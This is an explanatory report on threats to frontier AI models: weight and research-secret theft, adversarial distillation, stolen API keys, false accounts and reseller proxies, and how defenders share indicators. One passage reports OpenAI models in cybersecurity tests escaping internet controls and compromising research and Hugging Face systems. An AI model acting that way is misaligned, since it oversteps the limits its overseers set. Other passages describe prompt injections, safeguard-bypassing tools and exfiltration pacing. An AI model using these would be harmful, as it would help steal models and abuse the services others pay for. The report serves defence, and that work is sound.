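# Threats to frontier AI model access and integrity, and how defenders share indicators of them

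## What threatens access to a frontier model, and what threat intelligence is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People try to steal these models, use them without permission, train copies on their answers and change how they behave. The companies that build the models have begun to warn one another about these attempts, partly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

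*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, defines threats as "attempts to gain unauthorized access or manipulate frontier AI models". As examples of what members may share, the Forum lists information about threat actors (the people or groups behind an attempt), attack vectors (the routes they use to reach the model) and cyber-threat indicators (observable signs of an attack that others can check for).

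Security specialists traditionally protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Forum's definition covers the first two. Unauthorised access is mostly a breach of confidentiality, because someone gets what the owner meant to keep private. Manipulation is a breach of integrity, which *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. The Forum's definition leaves out availability, which means that the service keeps running. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses a broader definition, under which someone who floods a company's servers until no customer can get through is also a threat.

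Besides threats, Forum members exchange information about vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

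A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It works for anyone who types it, and the Forum counts it as a vulnerability. Another developer who hears of it can try the same wording on its own model and train against it. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, alleged in an April 2026 memo that coordinated campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, together with jailbreaking techniques, to extract capabilities from American models. Such a campaign is a threat, run by people with accounts and an aim, who will look for another jailbreak if a developer fixes the one they use. To stop them, the developer needs to know about the accounts and how the people running them work. If the model they copied could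 help someone design a pathogen, that ability is a capability of concern, whether or not anyone has attacked the model.

Flaws and threats can be hard to separate. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The Forum classes it as a vulnerability, although anyone who poisons a dataset is trying to manipulate a model. The model's susceptibility to poisoning is probably the flaw, and the poisoner is the threat. Knowing about the poisoner may matter more than it would in ordinary software. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of AI vulnerability and finds that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, often because they come from how a model learns and the data it learns from. A programmer can usually patch a faulty line of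 code, but a weakness that runs through everything a model has learned is likely to stay open longer, and attackers can keep exploiting it.

### What there is to attack

The weights are the most obvious target. They are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer, or retrain it for other purposes, with no further research. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a study of how attackers might steal weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct attack vectors, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. They also graded attackers by capacity, from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-resourced state operations.

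Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND study to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen technique doesn't give the thief a working model right away, but a thief with enough computing power and engineers can apply it to every model they build afterwards. In some cases, that makes it more valuable than any single set of weights. The paper lists 44 attack vectors. The 20 experts consulted for it rated human routes, such as cultivating an employee or listening to a careless one, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capacity. These ratings are expert judgement rather than a count of incidents,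 but incidents do occur. In 2024, US prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at Google with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Training data is a target in two ways, since an attacker may want to take it or to slip something into it.

Other attackers use the same routes as customers instead of breaking into the developer's internal network. Customers reach a model through an account, either in an app or through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Someone who steals an account can use the model at someone else's expense. A rival can also collect the model's answers at scale and without permission to train a model on them, which is called adversarial distillation. Reseller proxies sell access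 through accounts they control and hide the real user, so they can serve buyers whom the developer would turn away. Attackers may also want to read or override the system instructions, the text that a developer or business customer places ahead of a conversation to set the model's role and limits.

| Attacker | Aim | Typical route | Asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence service | Run the model, or learn to build one like it | Network intrusion, recruited staff | Weights, research secrets |
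| Insider | Take know-how to another company, or sell it | Copied files, conversation | Code, research secrets |
| Rival AI developer | Train its own model faster and for less | False accounts, reseller proxies | The model's answers, through the API |
| Criminal | Use or resell model time | Stolen keys and passwords | Accounts |
| Saboteur | Change how the model behaves | Poisoned data, tampering from inside | Training data, weights |
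| Hostile user | Read or override the rules set for the model | Crafted prompts | System instructions |

One attacker can appear in several rows. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of both distilling American models and tampering with one through its instructions. The agencies write that MiniMax used prompt injections (text written to pass for instructions) to try to make Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

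The table excludes criminals who buy an account legitimately and use it to write malware, because they are attacking the malware's victims and using the model only as a tool.

### Indicators, methods and attribution

The vocabulary for describing attackers comes from ordinary network security. Johnson and colleagues use "observable" for any event on a network or system, harmless or not. An observable becomes an indicator when it suggests that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have succeeded. Typical indicators are an internet address used to control infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, or a file's hash. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents and used to identify it.

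Tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, describe how an attacker works, at increasing levels of detail. Gaining initial access to a company is a tactic. Phishing, or sending deceptive messages, is a technique for doing so, and a procedure could be sending fake invoices to accounts staff at the end of the month. Threat intelligence is information about attackers that somebody has sorted, interpreted and given enough context for a defender to make a decision, so a list of addresses alone does not qualify.

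Suppose a clerk at one bank gets an email that looks like a notice from the payroll supplier and links to a login page. The clerk reports it. An analyst finds that the page's domain is one letter away from the supplier's real one and exists only to collect passwords. The analyst blocks the domain, notes when the email came and whom it targeted, and posts the details to the banks' information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which members of one sector exchange threat information. A second bank picks up the entry, perhaps automatically if the analyst used a machine-readable format such as STIX. Its security team adds the domain to the mail filter, which blocks the same email that afternoon before anyone sees it. The team also searches its old logs for the domain and finds that an employee opened the page the day before, so it resets that person's password and reports a second domain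 found in the same search.

Johnson and colleagues describe this as one organisation's detection becoming "another's prevention", a phrase they borrow from the security specialist Tony Sager. The second bank first had to judge whether to trust the entry, because if the analyst had mistyped it and listed the supplier's genuine domain, blocking that domain would have stopped the payroll. Defenders therefore tend to act at once on indicators from a source they trust and to test the rest. A company that cannot tolerate interruptions may choose only to watch for matches, without blocking them.

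The phishers, meanwhile, will register another domain. David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders start to block them. File hashes are at the bottom, because changing a single bit in a file gives it an entirely different hash. Internet addresses come next, and Bianco thinks a reasonably advanced attacker can switch those with little effort. Domains rank higher because the attacker has to register, pay for and host a new one, and it may take a day or two to become visible across the internet. Above domains are the artifacts an attack leaves on networks and machines, for example when a scanning program sends websites a name that is off by one space. The attacker has to work out how defenders recognised the program and then fix it. Next are tools. If defenders get good at recognising one, the attacker must find or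 write a replacement and learn to use it. At the top are TTPs, the attackers' methods. Attackers who can no longer use them have to learn new behaviour or give up.

Bianco wrote the post after the security company Mandiant published a long report on a Chinese hacking group in February 2013. Defenders focused on the report's list of domain names and gave much less attention to an appendix describing the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. Those tools would have been far harder for the hackers to replace than the domain names.

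The ranking reflects how hard each type of indicator is for an attacker to change, but the easily changed types can be more accurate. Bianco calls hashes the most accurate type, since two different files almost never share one. An attacker's method is harder to match precisely, and legitimate users may do something similar.

The bank doesn't need to know who the phishers are for any of this. Identifying them is called attribution, and it matters more when a company wants to anticipate an attacker's next move or a government wants to accuse somebody. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns against the company's Claude models to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax "with high confidence". The company relied on matching internet addresses, infrastructure indicators, request metadata and, in some cases, partners who had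 seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans.

The range of evidence is respectable, but Anthropic described it without publishing the records, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's embassy called the White House's broader April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names the same three developers and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It gives some support to Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have drawn on what American companies told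 them. The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government's role, and write only that it was "likely" aware.

### Attackers who are also customers

Nobody has an honest reason to visit the phishing domain, so the second bank loses nothing by blocking it. A company defending a model can seldom block users with so little risk, because many of the people it wants to stop have registered, paid and sent requests in the normal way.

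Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer using a coding tool could easily reach. Usage per account varied widely (Moonshot, by Anthropic's figures, put 3.4 million exchanges through some hundreds of accounts), but the average suggests how ordinary a single account can look. A single request can look ordinary too. In an example Anthropic gives, which approximates the prompts it saw, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business customer might write that. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

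According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), each collection method it describes resembles legitimate use. One method is to have a strong model grade another model's answers and explain its criteria in full. The explanations are good material for training a copy of the strong model, but researchers also request them every day because they now use models to grade tests that people once graded by hand. The Forum concludes that this overlap makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

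Bianco's pyramid helps explain why bans alone achieve little here. An account is about as easy to replace as an IP address. Anthropic found that a new account appeared whenever it closed an old one, and that a single proxy network was running more than 20,000 at once. Copyists can less easily reduce the number of requests they send, because the quality of a copied model depends partly on how many answers they collect. Defenders therefore do better to look for patterns of use than for individual accounts. But honest and dishonest customers have similar patterns of use, and the proxy network had mixed its distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so cutting off a suspicious stream may also cut off some innocent users.

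Any one company may also see too little of the pattern to recognize it. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese developers deliberately spread their requests over several model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which forward requests to many models and remove details about the user. Anthropic, OpenAI and a cloud company that sells access to Claude might each see a different part of a campaign, and each part could look like ordinary use.

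## Breaking in to steal weights and secrets

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model without an account, so the developer can't log their requests or cut them off. To get a copy, they usually have to break in or get help from an insider, and a break-in leaves different traces than a dishonest customer does.

Later work mostly builds on the 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed 32 specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies, and sorted 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these vectors against real targets, though seldom against AI companies. The study also set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

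| Level | Meant to stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of which accounts opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff work with the weights through restricted software and cannot simply copy them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
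| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

Developers and researchers have since adapted the scheme. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five "insight security levels" for research secrets, matched to the same five grades of attacker. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already have many of the measures at the lower levels in place. Anthropic wrote its own standard, ASL-3, and began applying it in May 2025. It covers roughly the attackers in RAND's third level, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines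 as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. The standard also excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic.

### Ways in

The most familiar way to break in is to log in as an employee. An intruder tricks someone into giving up a password, or finds a leaked one, and uses that account to reach others until one of them can open the weight storage. Nevo and colleagues recommend physical security keys, small devices that staff must have with them to log in, so that a stolen password is not enough. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use such a key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so an intruder with one stolen account would still have to fool a colleague. The permission also expires soon after it is granted.

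Attackers who phish an engineer's credentials leave unusual logins, such as one from an unfamiliar machine or at four in the morning. Sometimes the engineer's account also reads weight storage for the first time. That first read is of little use to other companies, because only the employer knows what is normal for that engineer. Other companies can use the phishing domain and the IP addresses behind the logins, since people who phish one developer's engineers will probably try another's.

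Intruders can also exploit flaws in software, including old ones. The 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, are more expensive. Nevo and colleagues warn defenders not to assume that a high price, such as an estimated $500,000 for a zero-day in the Chrome browser, would deter a state. States keep a stock of zero-days and use each one many times, so one more attack costs them little.

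A company may notice an intrusion when software on a server no longer matches a trusted reference copy, or when a machine contacts an address for the first time. These traces are the most useful to other AI companies because they run many of the same operating systems, browsers and machine-learning libraries. When one company reports an exploited flaw, the others can patch it, whether or not the same attacker ever targets them. Reports of malicious software packages, which attackers publish in the hope that developers will install them, are similarly useful.

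Insiders have fewer defenses to get past. RAND's catalogue includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. Its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have any access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. For SL3, the study suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights.

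The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024. According to the indictment, he took more than 500 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres and did not include model weights. He pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

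Each step left a record, but making PDFs of one's notes is not obviously theft. Coworkers sometimes notice more than the software does. Nevo and colleagues cite a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Companies can rarely share this sort of evidence, because a suspicion about a named employee may be wrong, and passing it to a competitor could ruin a career and invite a lawsuit. But they can share the method without naming anyone, and any company could then check its own logs for bulk uploads to personal accounts.

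Suppliers and contractors give an outsider some of an insider's advantages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to about 40 organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor.

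The group gained access to Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights. The Next Web reported that members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems. The group apparently didn't use the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. That seems right, but his conclusion that China must have got in already is a guess. Access by a hobbyist group that included a contractor is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service has managed.

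A developer could look for a contractor's account calling a model its contract doesn't cover, or for requests to an unpublished address. Warning other developers could help them too, because contractors often work for several. If a supplier loses data about how its clients name and store their models, a warning lets every client change those arrangements before somebody starts guessing model addresses.

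Weights have also leaked through trusted recipients, without anyone breaking into the developer. Nevo and colleagues know of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights leaked permanently. They point to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and someone posted them online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

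Finally, attackers can target the hardware. The catalogue runs from a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely to armed robbery and military seizure of a data centre. Masked thieves raided a Chicago data centre in 2007, and it wasn't the first time. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the keys, but it protects a running machine less, because the chips ordinarily need the weights in readable form to compute with them. The experts were therefore strongly interested in confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it. In 2024 they considered it promising but not ready for production.

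Signs of a physical break-in include door records, camera footage, missing devices, and devices that nobody remembers installing. RAND's third security level calls for hourly sweeps for people and roughly monthly sweeps for devices. A description of a planted device is worth sharing, particularly with other tenants of the same cloud provider, but door records are of little use to anyone outside the building.

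Decoys work against several of these routes. A company can leave a file that looks like model weights, or a password that opens nothing, where an intruder would find it. No employee needs to touch either one, so there are few innocent explanations when somebody does. RAND includes decoys in its third level, and Anthropic says it uses them. The company can share the intruder's address and tools, but it has good reason to keep the decoy's appearance and location secret.

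### How long a theft takes

Model weights are large, which helps defenders because copying them out over a network takes time. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending a terabyte over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second takes at least 13 minutes. If the company limits all traffic out of the protected system to one megabyte per second, the theft takes at least eleven and a half days, and somebody may notice before it finishes.

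RAND suggests much tighter limits for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. In one example, a server accepts any amount of code and data but sends back no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. In another, each approved researcher gets a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a ceiling of, say, 50 accounts.

Thieves can reduce the amount of data they need to move by rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, and the model will still work fairly well. Even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, because many large models consist of partly separate sections called experts. The table applies RAND's examples to a one-terabyte model.

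| What the thief takes | Unrestricted, 10 gigabits per second | 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | One account, 1 GB a month | One server, 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at one byte per number (1,000 GB) | 13 minutes | 20 months | 83 years | 285 years |
| Everything, at four bits per number (500 GB) | 7 minutes | 10 months | 42 years | 143 years |
| A quarter, at four bits per number (125 GB) | under 2 minutes | 2.5 months | 10 years | 36 years |

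Rounding and partial theft together cut the time by a factor of eight. Nevo and colleagues expect thieves to find ways to cut it further, and advise companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. Ordinary file compression probably adds little, because trained weights look a lot like random numbers.

Splitting the transfer helps a thief only if the company limits each account separately. Ten accounts then finish ten times sooner than one, which is why the 50-account column looks so much worse than the one beside it. If the limit covers everything that leaves the system, ten parallel streams each get a tenth of the allowance. The per-account quota is also hard to reconcile with another of RAND's suggestions, that total output should stay below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model that means 10 gigabytes a year, and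 a single researcher who uses the whole monthly quota takes 12. The quota makes sense for much larger models, or if one assumes that a thief will never control more than a few of the accounts.

Thieves can also spread the transfer over time to avoid triggering an alarm. If the alarm goes off when 10 gigabytes leave in a day, a thief who takes nine gigabytes a day will need 111 days for the full terabyte, or 56 for the four-bit copy. By then the developer may have released a better model, but a model that can help with weapons or hacking stays dangerous after it stops being the best.

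RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The limits are hard to apply to a public service. If it produces a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at roughly four bytes each, then about four megabytes per second leave the system as ordinary answers. A thief who could hide weights in that stream would have the terabyte in about three days. The company can't tighten the limit without turning customers away, so it has to control what goes out as well as how much. RAND proposes letting only the model's generated output leave such systems, through code that the security team has checked.

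This kind of limit doesn't protect research secrets, because the description of a new training method can fit in an email. It also doesn't stop someone who carries out a disk or finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server.

Two developers have publicly described such limits. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" controls on how much data can flow out of the systems that hold its weights. It expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken through most of its other defences would still struggle to finish before someone noticed. The controls also required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect intruders.

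OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that access to the parameters of unreleased models is "rate limited" and monitored, and that the environments in which models run restrict outgoing connections by default. It doesn't specify whether the rate limit counts bytes or requests. Futurism had reported in 2025 that OpenAI's computers blocked outside connections unless someone approved them. In August 2026, the company tightened controls on its riskier research work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it designed the new controls so that an intruder who takes over one task or supporting service can't reach the internet through that task or service alone. The company is also reducing the number of permanent access rights and improving its security logs.

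Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's framework gives a figure for the limit. The companies may not want thieves to know how slowly they must work to stay under it, but without a figure outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

Limits on outgoing data produce good warning signs. Nevo and colleagues suggest that companies watch for jumps in volume, unusually long connections, and outputs too large for a human to read. They also recommend adding up traffic across all of a user's sessions, and across all users, so that many small transfers show up as one large one. Most of these signs are meaningful only to the company that owns the traffic, but the destination of the data can matter to others, because the thief may be using the same server to collect their files.

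### What the public record shows

During 2025, Google's security analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups they track, but they did see frequent attempts to copy models from their answers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026). Google suggests the two findings are connected, because spies seeking technology used to have to break into a company's network, but when a company sells access to its model, they can try to copy some of the model's abilities as customers.

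Google is well placed to notice such attacks because it both develops frontier models and investigates intrusions at other companies. Its report is decent evidence that state groups were not persistently attacking AI developers all year, but much weaker evidence that none got in undetected. The report covers only groups Google tracks and attacks it saw, and attacks by the best-equipped states are hard to see. Nevo and colleagues write that most such intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If Google had a one-in-five chance of spotting a successful state theft in 2025 and reporting it by February, the lack of a report would reduce the odds that a theft took place by only a fifth.

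Companies don't always disclose the intrusions they find. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the hacker, but unless OpenAI warned other developers privately, those developers went 15 months without knowing to check their own forums for the same person.

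In July 2026, OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is isolating its test environments more strictly and tightening access to model weights.

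Two experts testified to the US Congress about AI security in June 2026, and neither mentioned stolen weights. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript. Sandra Joyce, who helps lead Google's threat intelligence work, concentrated in her opening statement on criminals and spies who use AI to hack. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, covered the same danger and added adversarial distillation. They may have left out stolen weights because thefts are rare, or because distillation is cheaper and easier to detect while it is happening. Companies that know of a theft also have reasons not to discuss it publicly.

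## Stolen keys, false accounts and resold access

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights still needs many expensive chips to run it. Someone who only wants the model's answers can use it where it already runs, through another customer's account or one opened under a false name.

### Stolen keys

Software gains access to a model by sending an API key, a long string of characters, with each request. The provider charges the key's owner even if someone else sent the request. Cloud credentials give access to an account at a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rents out computers as well as models. They are often worth more to a thief than an API key, because the thief can use them to switch on models that the victim has never used.

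Keys often leak when programmers carelessly publish code containing them on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Thieves also hijack employees' logged-in sessions. Some steal keys from the resellers' own software. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers regularly harvest keys from One API and New API, open-source programs that pool many keys behind one address. Known weaknesses in these programs include unchanged default passwords.

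A thief with a long list of keys has to find out which ones work. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes two scripts that test keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. They look up whose account each key belongs to and which models it can access, then send a one-word message and cap the length of the reply so that the test costs almost nothing. One script also checks the account for promotional credits, which show how much free use a thief could get.

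Thieves leave traces when they test stolen keys. A key previously used only to store files might suddenly be used to list the available models in several regions and send each model a single word. McCloskey published the hashes of both scripts, but the test itself is a more lasting sign because thieves need to know whether a key works before they use or sell it.

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the use of cloud-hosted models through stolen credentials or exposed servers. The practice resembles cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock in one day in July 2024, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over 100000 day*.

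The latest figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a November report on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). Some victims incurred charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). These are the worst cases among organisations that Mandiant helped, so they are poor evidence of what a typical theft looks like or how large the whole trade is.

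Attempts are common. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Pillar Security researchers, who found the campaign, described a supply chain for finding exposed servers, checking that they worked and selling access to them.

Google saw a similar division of labour. Some criminals break in, and others run "LLM Mixers", Google's term for services that combine stolen keys behind one address and sell access to it. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company incurred almost $1 million in charges. The service would have needed some 16,000 monthly payments to cover that bill. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, names Jet Night, a service with a plan at that price, and writes that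 Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

The owner of a stolen key gets the bill, and the model's developer may earn money from the theft until the victim disputes the charges. In one of Google's cases, the thief kept creating and deleting service accounts, which are logins for programs, and watched the cloud provider's billing page to track the victim's charges. Google recommends spending caps and advises companies to treat any unauthorised model service as a critical security incident.

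Stolen keys also hide the person using the model. If a developer notices requests for help with malware, its records may lead to a retailer that published a key by mistake. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

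In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys for the Azure OpenAI service to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. That December Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote tools to get past the service's safeguards. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. Users made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

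The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but the sender had a grudge, so the figure may be unreliable. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

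Microsoft considers the reaction proof of a "powerful deterrent impact". The lawsuit clearly frightened some members and gave Microsoft information it could not have got by cancelling keys. But Google's figures from 2026 suggest that the wider trade continued.

### False accounts

The owner of a stolen key eventually notices unexpected charges and reports them, but an account registered under false details has no legitimate owner to do so.

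Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has refused any company more than half owned by firms based there. A customer needs a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address to register. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie too.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an industry in which merchants register accounts in bulk and other services provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards. To pass the selfie check, sellers can use AI-generated documents and faces, or send agents to lower-income countries to recruit people who will complete it in person. Qian learned of the recruitment through informal conversations and desk research, so it's unclear how common it is.

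People who run many accounts have trouble finding a separate payment card for each one. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical request patterns at coordinated times. The US agencies' September advisory also lists similar registration and payment details as a warning sign, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

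Fraudsters also apply through programmes meant for students, security researchers and start-ups. Anthropic says these are the routes most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened its checks on them. The programmes probably attract fraudsters because they often offer discounts and because even a real student or two-person start-up has little history for a company to verify. Some resellers collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, so a thousand registrations would give them $5,000 worth of use.

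Other accounts belong to paying subscribers but serve far more people than they should. A premium subscription has a flat price, and the same use through the API can cost much more. Qian describes resellers who split one $200 monthly plan among several customers and give each an hourly allowance. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese AI companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. They single out StepFun, which allegedly spread its sessions across a pool of employee accounts.

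The agencies advise developers to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to look for new accounts that reach their limit immediately. Most people take a while to find uses for a new tool and don't work all night, whereas a group sharing an account can use it around the clock. A programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight may produce a similar pattern.

### One request through a proxy

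Reseller proxies, which Chinese developers call transfer stations (中转站), sell access through these accounts. The advisory describes a "gray market" of these proxies that Chinese AI companies use to get around regional restrictions and make their requests harder to trace.

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to fix a bug. She pays a transfer station through Alipay and receives a key that works only there. She changes one setting in her coding tool so that it sends requests to the station's server instead of Anthropic's. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a server checks the customer's key, picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. The server then relays the answer to her and records how many tokens she used. In this example, the account is with a cloud platform that offers Claude.

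| Stage | What happens | What Anthropic can see | What Anthropic cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her computer | The tool sends her question and some of her code to the proxy | Nothing | Her name, location and payment |
| Proxy | The server replaces her key and removes details about her | Nothing | The proxy's customer list and the rest of its pool |
| Pooled account | The request counts towards one customer's usage | Perhaps an account number and its total usage | How many people share the account, and whether its owner is real |
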